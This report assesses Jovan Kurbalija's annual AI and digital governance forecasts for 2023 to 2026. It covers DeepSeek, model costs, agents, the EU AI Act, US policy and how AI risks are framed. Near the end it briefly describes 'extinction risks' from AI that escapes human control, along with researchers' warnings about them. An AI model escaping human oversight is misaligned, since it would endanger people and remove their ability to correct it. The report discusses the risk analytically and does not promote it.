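# Jovan Kurbalija's annual predictions for AI and digital governance

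## Who Jovan Kurbalija is and how the yearly forecast is made

Jovan Kurbalija is the founding director of DiploFoundation (Diplo), an organisation in Geneva that trains diplomats. Every January he gives a public forecast of the year ahead in digital governance, meaning the rules, institutions and negotiations that deal with the internet, data and AI. Diplo publishes the forecasts on Digital Watch, its online observatory of digital policy. AI governance was the eleventh of twelve headings in the forecast for 2023, but AI has been in the event's title since 2024.

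### The forecaster

Besides Diplo, Kurbalija heads the Geneva Internet Platform, a digital policy centre that Diplo runs with Swiss support. In the forecast session for 2025, he described himself as one of the designers of the Working Group on Internet Governance (transcript in Digital Watch, 2025). The UN Secretary-General set up the group in 2004, midway through the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), to work out what "internet governance" meant and who should take part in it. The summit later created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting on digital policy that makes no binding decisions. Kurbalija later worked with the Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which reported in 2019. There he proposed that the IGF host a help desk where governments could seek help with, for example, a child-safety law. By his own account, bureaucracy weakened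 the proposal until nothing came of it.

So he forecasts processes that he helped to build, and he knows the people in them. Before the 2025 session, he asked people in Geneva about the e-commerce talks at the World Trade Organization. He told his audience that those deeply involved had given him contradictory answers, and guessed that the result would be watered down. He also wanted the follow-up to WSIS to converge with the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation, because two parallel systems would burden small countries. These opinions are his own. He told the same audience that there is no Diplo view, because an organisation of teachers should not preach.

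Diplo has a stake in AI, though, because it builds its own systems and teaches other people to build theirs. In the session for 2026, which Digital Watch (2026) transcribed, Kurbalija named small, locally run AI as one of three technical developments to watch and gave Diplo's in-house work as an example. He would presumably like that prediction to come true.

### From the January talk to the year-end reflection

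The series began in 2011. Digital Watch's *12 digital governance and diplomacy trends of 2023* (2023) is numbered as the 13th edition and lists the previous twelve, one for each year from 2011 to 2022. If no year has been skipped since, the 2026 forecast is the 16th. Kurbalija did not write every edition himself; Diplo's researchers prepared the 2019 one in the tradition he had started, according to *Diplo's crystal ball exercise*, a notice on the digital trade website eTrade for all.

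Kurbalija explained the procedure at the start of the 2025 session. The forecast begins with an hour-long online talk in early January, with questions from the audience. A longer written text follows, giving a prediction and the reasons for it under each heading. Diplo tracks the subjects through the year. At the end of the year, it adds a reflection on what happened next to the January prediction so that readers can compare them.

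The forecast's headings change over time, though less than the news does. The 2023 edition had twelve, Kurbalija announced twelve topics for 2025, and the 2026 session had ten. He said in 2026 that those ten had structured the sessions for at least six years. This is true of the core topics of technology, geopolitics, security, human rights, the economy, standards and content, which appear in both 2023 and 2026. But the 2023 list also had separate entries for data governance, AI governance, the future of work, and the group formed by India, Brazil and South Africa. By 2026 these were no longer headings, and development and the environment had been added.

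Kurbalija's predictions draw on history, analysis of media and policy documents, and his own experience with AI. He supported his forecast for Donald Trump's second presidency with 150 years of American telecommunications policy. Diplo uses an AI system to track how often the media mention different kinds of AI risk, and it also analyses policy documents. Kurbalija spent the holidays before the 2025 talk using a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and he treated its low reported training cost as the critical development of the last weeks of 2024.

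*Tech Continuity in President Trump's First 100 Days* (2025), published on the internet industry website CircleID, is an example of the tracking stage. In January, Kurbalija had predicted mostly continuity in Trump's technology policy. In this follow-up he still found continuity, but he now put a trade war set off by American tariffs first among the dangers to it. He also named four points of strain, including digital taxes, which he had told his January audience to watch.

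The year-end reflections are harder to use for checking the predictions. Digital Watch's *2023 Recap of AI developments* is one of twelve year-end pages whose headings stay close to those of January. "Less hype, more impact" is unchanged for technology, but others changed with events. The economy heading, for example, listed trade, taxation and cryptocurrencies in January and later became a question about whether a bubble was about to burst. The overview of AI runs from Karel Čapek's 1921 play about robots to ChatGPT but doesn't assess any of the January predictions, so readers have to work out for themselves which came true.

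Diplo made the 2026 edition more interactive. eTrade for all's *Forecast 2026* (2026) invited participants to place a "bet" beforehand by dividing 100 units among the resources that AI needs. In the session, the moderator, Su Sonia Herring, listed the options as hardware, software, knowledge and data, human resources, and organisation or governance. She also announced that Diplo's own AI would follow the predictions during the year, and asked participants to type in questions for it to monitor, such as whether the AI bubble would burst. Tracking questions is in principle an improvement, because a question fixed in January is much harder to reinterpret in December than a heading.

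### How reliable the records are

The four forecasts about AI, for 2023 to 2026, appeared in different forms, which matters when the verdict on a prediction depends on its exact wording.

The 2023 forecast has three written versions: the long text on Digital Watch, a newsletter summary from Digital Watch (2023), and an article signed by Kurbalija, CircleID's *Digital Governance in 2023* (2023). The signed article is the best guide to his wording. None of the three was carefully edited. The long text was published with unfilled placeholders ("more than XXX submarine cables"), and the signed article lists 5.4 million internet users worldwide instead of 5.4 billion.

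The 2024 forecast is the worst documented. Kurbalija gave the talk on 11 January 2024, and eTrade for all's *AI and Digital Predictions for 2024* (2024) referred people planning to attend to a page of reflections on 2023. A written forecast probably existed too, since Digital Watch's newsletter *DW Weekly #141* (2024), published the day before the talk, referred readers to Diplo's predictions for the year. But the forecast has to be read in Digital Watch's *AI and Digital Predictions for 2024 report* (2024), which Diplo's software generated from the recording. The report carries a disclaimer that its accuracy can't be guaranteed, and it has apparent errors, such as "Charge EPT" for ChatGPT and a question about "big tech countries" that seems to have been about big technology companies. The 2024 predictions can therefore be judged on their general sense, but hardly ever on their exact wording.

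The 2025 and 2026 forecasts have transcripts. The 2025 transcript gives the spoken version; Kurbalija promised to release the full written text, with all twelve topics, the day after the talk. The Internet Society's *Diplo 2026 Forecast* (2026) also offers a recording of the 2026 forecast. The transcripts contain errors. In the 2025 transcript, Kurbalija seems to credit diplomats with negotiating the "GDPR", the EU's 2016 data protection law, in 2024, but he must have meant the Global Digital Compact (GDC).

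Each transcript has a summary above it in the same automated style as the 2024 report, and these summaries are the greater risk. The 2025 summary calls Trump's presidency "hypothetical", although he had won the election two months earlier and Kurbalija was talking about the inauguration twelve days away. A reader who relied on it would mistake a forecast about a known president for speculation about who might be president. The signed articles and transcripts are better sources, and the summaries are useful only for finding the relevant passage.

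### Why he thinks governance is easy to predict

In the long 2023 text, Kurbalija wrote that digital governance is easy to predict because it changes much more slowly than digital technology. Looking back over twelve editions, he found only a few real shocks, such as Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance and the digital side of the war in Ukraine. He said governance had changed slowly because technology companies had lobbied effectively for the status quo and governments had been timid, since critics attacked almost any attempt at regulation, even reasonable ones.

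His main example was what he called the "1998 deals". Within a few months that year, ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, was founded, the UN began discussing information security, the World Trade Organization took up electronic commerce, and the International Telecommunication Union decided to hold the summit that became WSIS. The number of internet users then grew from 147 million to about 5.5 billion, and the same arrangements were still in place in 2023.

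If little changes from one year to the next, a forecaster who predicts "no major change" in every negotiation will be right most of the time, so a long run of correct predictions is evidence of patience more than insight. Predicting when that pattern will break is a harder test. Kurbalija tried to do this in the same text, arguing that governance would speed up in 2023 and after, for the first time in decades, because companies now wanted predictable rules and the pandemic had made governments less hesitant. If he was right, the method he had used for twelve years was about to become less dependable.

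For technology, he relies on a different pattern, the hype cycle, a curve drawn by the consulting firm Gartner to describe how expectations of a new technology change over time. A breakthrough sets off excitement, which climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations". Disappointment follows, in the "trough of disillusionment". Then people slowly learn what the technology is good for (the "slope of enlightenment"), until ordinary profitable use levels out on the "plateau of productivity". In the signed article, Kurbalija wrote that technologies had followed this pattern since he began forecasting in 2011. He thought 2023 would be a quiet year for invention. He expected most technologies to follow the pattern again that year, but thought AI might skip the trough and go straight towards the plateau.

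The curve is a useful corrective to January enthusiasm, but it has a serious gap as a forecasting tool because it doesn't specify how long the peak lasts or how deep the trough goes. If a technology hasn't disappointed anyone yet, a forecaster can always say that it is about to. "AI is past the hype" becomes a prediction only when it comes with a date and something to measure.

### What can be scored

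Kurbalija mixes four kinds of statement, often within one paragraph. Predictions of dated events are the easiest to check. In January 2025, for example, he predicted that one of Trump's first executive orders would revoke Joe Biden's order on AI. Predictions that a trend will continue are far more common and seldom fail, such as his 2023 forecast that tension between the United States and China would not ease. He also makes conditional predictions, which can be tested only if the condition is met. In 2025 he said that if the United States forced TikTok into American ownership, other countries might demand the same kind of local control over Instagram and YouTube. The rest is advice, which cannot be tested as a forecast. For example, he says governments should regulate the uses of AI and leave algorithms alone.

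Two predictions from the signed 2023 article show how little a hit can mean, and how a prediction can avoid being tested at all.

The first is that new iPhones would charge with a standard USB-C cable in 2023. This was correct, as Apple released the iPhone 15 with a USB-C port that September. But the EU had adopted its common-charger directive in late 2022, which required the change for new phones from 28 December 2024, so Kurbalija only had to guess whether Apple would switch in 2023 or wait another year.

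The second concerns Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter in October 2022. Kurbalija wrote that if Musk managed to govern content there effectively and with respect for rights, his success would be a strong argument for letting platforms regulate themselves. If he failed, which Kurbalija thought more likely, it would show that parliaments and international bodies had to step in. Either way, the experiment would clarify who can govern content and how. This may well be a sensible way to think about Twitter, but it is empty as a prediction because either outcome would confirm it.

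He also gives no probabilities. His forecasts run on phrases such as "likely", "my bet" and "a good chance" (the last about the EU's AI Act), and the cost of this is easy to calculate. Forecasters commonly grade themselves with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

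Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Over ten such forecasts with eight hits, the average is 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. With only five hits the average is 0.34, which is worse than 0.25, and the forecaster learns that 80% was overconfident. A forecast of "a good chance" can't be scored this way because the reader doesn't know what probability the forecaster meant. If it means 60%, a hit scores 0.16 and a miss 0.36; if it means 90%, a hit scores 0.01 and a miss 0.81. The reader therefore can't check whether the forecaster's confidence was justified.

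The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, used simpler forms of discipline. In ECFR's *2025*, it gave its predictions for 2024 seven out of ten, admitted that it had expected Biden to keep the presidency, and chose predictions for the next year with clear yes-or-no outcomes.

Kurbalija's predictions come without probabilities, so this report judges them more coarsely, with four possible verdicts. A prediction held if what he described happened in substance within the year or by the date he gave. It partly held if one distinct part came true and another did not, or if the event came late or in a much weaker form. It failed if the time ran out without the event, or if things went the other way. It is not scorable if no outcome could have shown it wrong, as with the one about Musk's Twitter. Advice and scenarios whose condition never arose get no verdict. The evidence for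 2026 runs to early December, so a verdict of failure is provisional for any prediction that still has a few weeks left.

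## Predictions about how AI technology would develop

Kurbalija notices early when a technology trend is fading or a model has become cheap, but he tends to underestimate the largest AI models. He has repeatedly expected them to run into limits, and they have kept improving.

### The quiet year of 2023

In January 2023, Kurbalija wrote on CircleID that a "quiet year in technological developments" would give people room to think about the digital future and time to set standards for AI, the metaverse and quantum computing. Nobody had started the year by announcing a next big thing, and the CES electronics show in Las Vegas had offered mostly bigger screens. He also expected a possible recession to drive investors into safe assets, leaving less money for the next big thing.

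AI was Kurbalija's one major exception, because of its "steady momentum". OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In the longer text on Digital Watch, he took this as a sign that AI was maturing, and argued that using it productively would depend less on new technology than on changing how organisations are run.

On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. By December, Clarke and Donnellan (2023), writing for Australia's science agency CSIRO, described a year of extraordinary leaps in which generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) had "exploded into the mainstream". Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January. Start-up funding as a whole fell in 2023, so Kurbalija was right about investors' general mood, but the next big thing had already arrived and was well funded. His "quiet year" forecast failed. Although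 he had exempted AI from it, AI dominated the year too thoroughly for the forecast to hold, and "steady" was a poor description of what happened.

He did better on the technologies that were fading. Meta had rebuilt its business around the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds. It had aimed for 500,000 monthly users on its platform Horizon Worlds, cut the target to 280,000, and had fewer than 200,000 at the time of the forecast. Only 9% of the spaces on the platform had drawn more than 50 visitors. Blockchain, the shared ledger behind bitcoin, was suffering from the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Kurbalija predicted that both would become less visible, and they did. In January 2025 he asked his audience whether they had heard any serious discussion of blockchain lately, and a year later his moderator remarked that almost no one mentioned either word any more. These are impressions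 from inside Diplo, though few people would dispute them. He also called the metaverse's slowdown temporary and 2023 a year of regrouping before growth. Nearly four years later that growth hasn't come, but he gave no date for it, so this part of the prediction can't be scored.

Kurbalija's prediction of a "quantum winter" was partly correct. He took the phrase from the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder and used it to mean less enthusiasm among investors for quantum computing. Private investment in quantum start-ups fell in 2023 from a record in 2022, but the decline was mild and short. In the January 2025 session, he was already warning a questioner not to let quantum become the new hype.

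### Everyday uses, small models and scarce data

Kurbalija's main prediction for 2024 was that people would start asking what AI does for them day to day, according to the machine-written summary on Digital Watch. This was a fairly safe prediction after a year like 2023, and Clarke and Donnellan had reported the same expectation from Australian experts a month earlier. The prediction proved correct. *15 predictions for 2025* (2024), a retrospective by the technology newsletter Platformer, put ChatGPT at more than 300 million weekly users and described generative AI as spreading everywhere, often badly. For example, Google's AI search summaries had suggested that people eat rocks.

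His second claim was that the cost of training a language model was no longer a major hurdle for "bottom-up AI", his name for small models that people and organisations run and control themselves. The summary's evidence is that some models now ran on notebooks, but this concerns the cost of running a finished model rather than training one. Running one on a laptop was already cheap before he spoke. O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2024), a monthly digest for programmers, had just recommended a tool for doing it, with a warning to have plenty of memory. Training a leading model was still expensive, and Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the hardware behind GPT-4 at a few hundred million dollars or more. The same talk listed a "major competition for computational power" among the issues of 2024, which fits badly with the idea that processing capacity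 had stopped mattering. The prediction partly held, because small models became affordable even though almost no one could afford to train the best ones.

In his third and more ambitious prediction, Kurbalija expected the largest companies, including OpenAI, to soon exhaust the supply of text, which language models need in enormous amounts. He noted that OpenAI was already making synthetic data, meaning text written by models to train other models. In slides that April, DiploFoundation (2024) reasoned that privacy and intellectual property law would limit what the "quantitative" approach could collect, and that future breakthroughs would depend on a "qualitative" one, with small models, carefully annotated data and close work between people and machines. Georgetown University also mentioned forecasts of a bottleneck in public text and recommended watching small-data methods.

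Diplo's prediction that text would soon run out cannot be scored, because "soon" has no date. The conclusion Diplo drew from it failed, because even if text was running low, the largest models did not slow down. The large laboratories found another source of improvement in reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem in steps before answering. Much of that training rewards a model for reaching an answer that a computer can check, as in mathematics or programming, so it depends less on new human text. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which reasoning models drove.

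### DeepSeek

The best call in the series came on 8 January 2025, when Kurbalija singled out DeepSeek's cheap new model. He said it had cost $5 million to train on an older generation of Nvidia chips, and asked whether huge investment in Nvidia and hardware was still justifiable.

Nineteen days later investors asked the same question. DeepSeek had released a second model, R1, on 20 January, and a free chatbot that rose to the top of Apple's App Store, as Lowy Institute's *DeepSeek diplomacy* (2025) recounts. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Communications of the ACM (2025) wrote that few people, if any, had seen it coming. Kurbalija's prediction held because he had picked the right company and the right reason for the worry, although he didn't predict a crash on any date and the model that set it off wasn't out when he spoke.

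He was less careful with the details. The model he was talking about was DeepSeek-V3, and the training figure came from the company's own technical report:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per chip-hour = $5.576 million

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the run took a little under two months, and the total is roughly what it would have cost to rent them for that time. DeepSeek stated that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the machines. It is therefore not comparable with Stanford's figure for GPT-4, which is for hardware, or with the billions that investors put into OpenAI as a company, which is the comparison Kurbalija made. The day before the talk, Loukides (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Radar Trends to Watch*, putting the training cost at about a tenth of that of other top models, which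 is still a remarkable saving. Kurbalija also said that Chinese companies could still import these chips, but the United States had banned their sale to China in October 2023.

Kurbalija overstated V3's performance when he claimed that it beat all other models, including OpenAI's, on nine measures out of ten, with mathematics as the exception. Loukides had it "on a par with the other top models", and the Lowy Institute called DeepSeek's model comparable to GPT-4. Kurbalija was also wrong about mathematics, which was one of V3's best subjects in DeepSeek's own tests. V3 beat every rival there that answered without long step-by-step reasoning, but it trailed on factual questions in English. DeepSeek left reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 out of that comparison.

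### Cheap, local and open models in 2026

Kurbalija based the technology part of his 2026 forecast on lessons he drew from DeepSeek. In the talk, transcribed as Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026), he named three things to watch: AI becoming a commodity, bottom-up AI, and open-source development.

His example of the first was Apple, which he said had slowed work on its own language model because there were already thousands to choose from. In IBM's *The trends that will shape AI and tech in 2026*, an IBM architect similarly predicted "a bit of a commodity point" after which companies would compete on whole systems rather than models.

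Falling prices support these predictions. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop and much steeper than the average.

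The forecast that AI would become a commodity partly held. Any fixed level of ability soon becomes nearly free, but the newest models are not interchangeable in the way that copper from different suppliers is. When Epoch AI (November 2026) graded models by hand on its own staff's work, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Customers also pay heavily for the best models. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the revenue growth of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026.

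On bottom-up AI, Kurbalija predicted that small language models would "definitely" run on the servers of companies and institutions in 2026, and he was inclined to bet on mobile phones too. Digital Watch's *Weekly #244 Looking ahead* (2026), the written version, repeats the prediction about servers but doesn't mention phones. The prediction came true, but it could hardly have failed, since Diplo was already running its own models and he had described models on notebooks two years earlier. He made no forecast on the harder question of whether a personal AI would stay under its owner's control or report to a central system, which he called the critical issue for 2026. Todd's revenue figures suggest that people still use the central systems a great deal.

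His third trend was the strongest. He expected open source to become one of the main fields of geopolitical competition, after the Chinese releases of 2025 and the American and European responses to them. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). The chairs called this a security risk that would take years to undo. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. The prediction held, since these events are very close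 to what Kurbalija had described.

### The plateau

Asked whether there was an AI investment bubble, Kurbalija replied that language models had conceptual, mathematical and technical limits and were "hitting the platform" of their efficiency (he almost certainly said or meant "plateau"). He said more Nvidia cards would not bring better answers. He had earlier described an "AI Pareto paradox", named after the economist's rule that a small share of causes produces most of the effects. He said 80% of the investment goes into technology and hardware and yields marginal improvements, while companies neglect knowledge, skills and organisation. He gave no measurements for these claims.

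Mathematics is a good place to test the claim, because a computer can check a proof line by line, and AI's answers there became substantively better in late 2026. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) reported that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of a separate refutation on 16 October with no human input. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann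 hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) recorded that the Lean community certified it the next day.

A few spectacular proofs could hide a slowdown elsewhere, so broader measurements matter too. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. It concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as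 fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and models from all developers together gave 1.4. The size of the acceleration is therefore uncertain, and outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But every figure in that range is above 1, and a plateau would need a figure near zero.

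In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that publicly available models were also improving rapidly and that this improvement was getting harder to measure.

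Kurbalija's forecast of a plateau failed, and it missed by more than any of his other technology predictions. He might answer that his point was about chips, since METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current speed-up comes from AI helping with the research, which is different from buying more hardware. But reasoning models do better partly because they compute for longer on each question, so using more computing power still improves answers, which he said had stopped happening. A better defence is that the gains are largest where someone can state the task exactly and check the result. In Epoch AI's hand-graded test, none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, and they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. These weaknesses are real, but they don't show that the models had stopped improving, as he claimed.

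### Agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a programmer's terminal. Kurbalija deliberately left agents off his 2026 list, saying they "won't be the critical development". He explained that their success now depended on people adopting them rather than on better models, and that organisations take much longer to change than software. He pointed to AI companies moving into consultancy to find out why customers made so little use of the AI they already had available. He expected agents to have some good applications but not to cause a revolution.

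As a judgement of what agents could do, this looked wrong within months. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Sumner moved Bun, a widely used programming tool of about 535,000 lines, from one programming language to another in 11 days, as the only engineer supervising Claude. According to Engineer's Codex (November 2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, writing more than 800,000 lines of new code. One engineer did most of that work with a team in support, and put the AI bill at about $120,000 for a job that would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

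He was much closer on adoption. Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In McKinsey's survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies saw any effect of AI on operating profit, no higher a share than before. These figures cover all kinds of AI, so they don't isolate agents, but the profit figure should have risen if agents had already transformed ordinary business.

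Programming gives a sharper test because agents are strongest there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Most of the gain disappears between the code and the finished product. People still organise the reviewing, testing and release decisions, which is where Kurbalija said the delay would be.

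The delay is not universal. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later had to reverse did not rise. The firm's management had decided to reorganise the work, which most firms have not done. In the Census figures, more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. Heavy use by companies like these would help to explain how Todd could find revenue growing eightfold while three quarters of businesses bought nothing. Kurbalija was wrong to leave agents off a list of technical developments to watch, but right that organisations would be slow to use them, an argument he had first made about ChatGPT in January 2023.

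## Predictions about AI regulation and international governance

Kurbalija predicted regulation well when a law or negotiation already had a timetable. He was worse at predicting which dangers governments would stay focused on. The AI incidents of 2026 also weakened his case for regulating only how AI is used.

### Two forecasts with dates

In January 2023, Kurbalija wrote on CircleID that there was "a good chance" of the EU adopting its AI Act in early 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and places heavy obligations on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024, and the member states gave final approval on 21 May. The prediction held, although late May is somewhat late to count as early 2024.

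Kurbalija's prediction that the AI Act would pass was reasonable but not obvious. The member states had agreed their position in December 2022, and everyone involved wanted to finish before the European elections of June 2024. Then ChatGPT spread, and lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models, a change described in the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025). France, Germany and Italy were still resisting binding rules for those models in November 2023, weeks before the final deal. Kurbalija made his prediction when the outcome was harder to know, a year before the law firm Wiggin made its own forecast. Wiggin's *Technology predictions*, written at the end of 2023, could already report that the Act "passed as expected".

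Kurbalija's second, easier forecast, made on 8 January 2025, was that one of Trump's first executive orders on 20 January would revoke Biden's order on AI. Biden's order, signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office, in an order that cancelled 78 of Biden's executive actions. The prediction was correct, but Republicans had promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform, so only the timing was in real doubt. Kurbalija also expected Trump's replacement order to stress innovation, skills and competitiveness. Trump's order of 23 January covered innovation and competitiveness, and he signed another on AI education in April.

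### Ethics codes, rules from Brussels and Section 230

Kurbalija predicted that 2023 would end "ethics washing", which he linked to an inflation of declarations and guidelines on AI and ethics. The prediction failed by his own count. In *From Hammurabi to ChatGPT* (Modern Diplomacy, 2025), he complained that the AI ethics industry "has exploded", with over 1,000 codes, declarations and guidelines, which he compared to safety seminars for arsonists.

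He had also expected a move from ethical debate to practical rules, which happened mostly after 2023. Besides the EU's Act, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024. Fritz and Giardini (2024), who had counted more than 2,500 digital policy developments in 2023, also expected binding AI rules to come next. However, *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (Marwala, 2026) still described turning ethical principles into working governance as "the next step".

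For 2024, Kurbalija predicted that EU rules would keep spreading abroad. MIT Technology Review's *What's next for AI regulation in 2024?* (2024) explains this "Brussels effect", a term coined by the law professor Anu Bradford. Companies that want to sell in the EU must follow its rules, and other governments copy them, as happened with the EU's data protection law. The effect has been modest for AI. South Korea passed a law in December 2024 that, like the EU's AI Act, puts extra duties on riskier systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused.

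Meanwhile, the EU has postponed much of its AI Act. Parliament approved a set of changes in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the member states approved them later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply (Mills, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, 2026). AI built into products already covered by other safety laws has until August 2028.

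The Act's duties have changed little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act is too demanding and the EU has only gained time. The EU even tightened some rules, and ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* points to wider restrictions on non-consensual sexual deepfakes. The Brussels forecast therefore partly held. The Act survived, but other governments have less reason to copy rules that the EU is putting off.

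Section 230 of a 1996 American law protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. In January 2025, Kurbalija called its reform a "slight possibility" under Trump, noting that both parties wanted change for different reasons. No reform came that year, so his caution was justified. Congress did pass a narrower law in April 2025, which Trump signed in May. It requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a complaint. Digital Watch's *How early internet choices shaped today’s AI*, a summary of a later Kurbalija blog post, describes Section 230's protection as still in place.

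Kurbalija's argument is weaker when he treats Section 230 as the main obstacle to holding AI companies responsible. In CircleID's *Rethinking AI Regulation*, he compared it to a rule that would let a carmaker escape blame for faulty brakes by claiming that the car drove itself. But Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the provision, pointed out in Fortune (2023) that it doesn't protect anyone who creates content, even in part, and that generative AI creates content. On their reading, Section 230 protects a social network that hosts a deepfake but not the company whose model produced it.

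### The fear of extinction shrinks and returns

Kurbalija's view of regulation depends on which AI risks he takes most seriously. Kurbalija, in *How can we deal with AI risks?*, written a week after the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, sorted them into three classes:

- **Existing risks** are harms that people already know, such as lost jobs, fake videos, and the misuse of personal data. He thought that current law could often deal with them.
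- **Exclusion risks** come from a few companies controlling most of the world's AI knowledge, which he thought could happen within 5 to 10 years. Competition law is one possible remedy.
- **Extinction risks** come from AI that escapes human control and threatens humanity's survival. He called these the "unknown unknowns".

Kurbalija complained that the Bletchley declaration focused on the third class, mentioned the first in passing and left out the second. He didn't want governments to ignore extinction, and suggested borrowing the precautionary principle from climate policy. By February 2025 he had become more dismissive, and he defined that principle as acting only when risks are very likely. It usually means almost the reverse, that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious harm.

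In the January 2025 talk, transcribed by Digital Watch, Kurbalija showed the three classes of risk as circles, sized using Diplo's tracking of media mentions and policy documents. The sizes had changed since May 2023, when leading scientists signed public warnings about extinction. By January 2024, the extinction circle had shrunk and the circle for existing risks had grown. He saw the same shift in the AI summits, from Bletchley to Seoul in May 2024 and then Paris, whose February 2025 programme emphasised shared AI resources, development and open source.

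The method measures attention to extinction risk rather than the risk itself. Mentions of extinction can fall because the risk has fallen or because journalists have moved on. Kurbalija also gave no counts in the talk, so his audience couldn't tell how large the shift was.

The forecast did hold for 2025, though. At the Paris summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. Sixty countries backed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Promise versus Reality* (2025) treated the summit as a symbol of the divide between national approaches.

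Fear that AI could cause human extinction returned in autumn 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about this risk, and that public attention to it had surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). In October, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

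Kurbalija saw the shrinking of the group warning about human extinction from AI as a return to common sense after a period of hype, though he never promised that the group would stay small. That view looks less convincing now that the warnings come from people who did safety work inside AI companies.

### Regulating uses and leaving models alone

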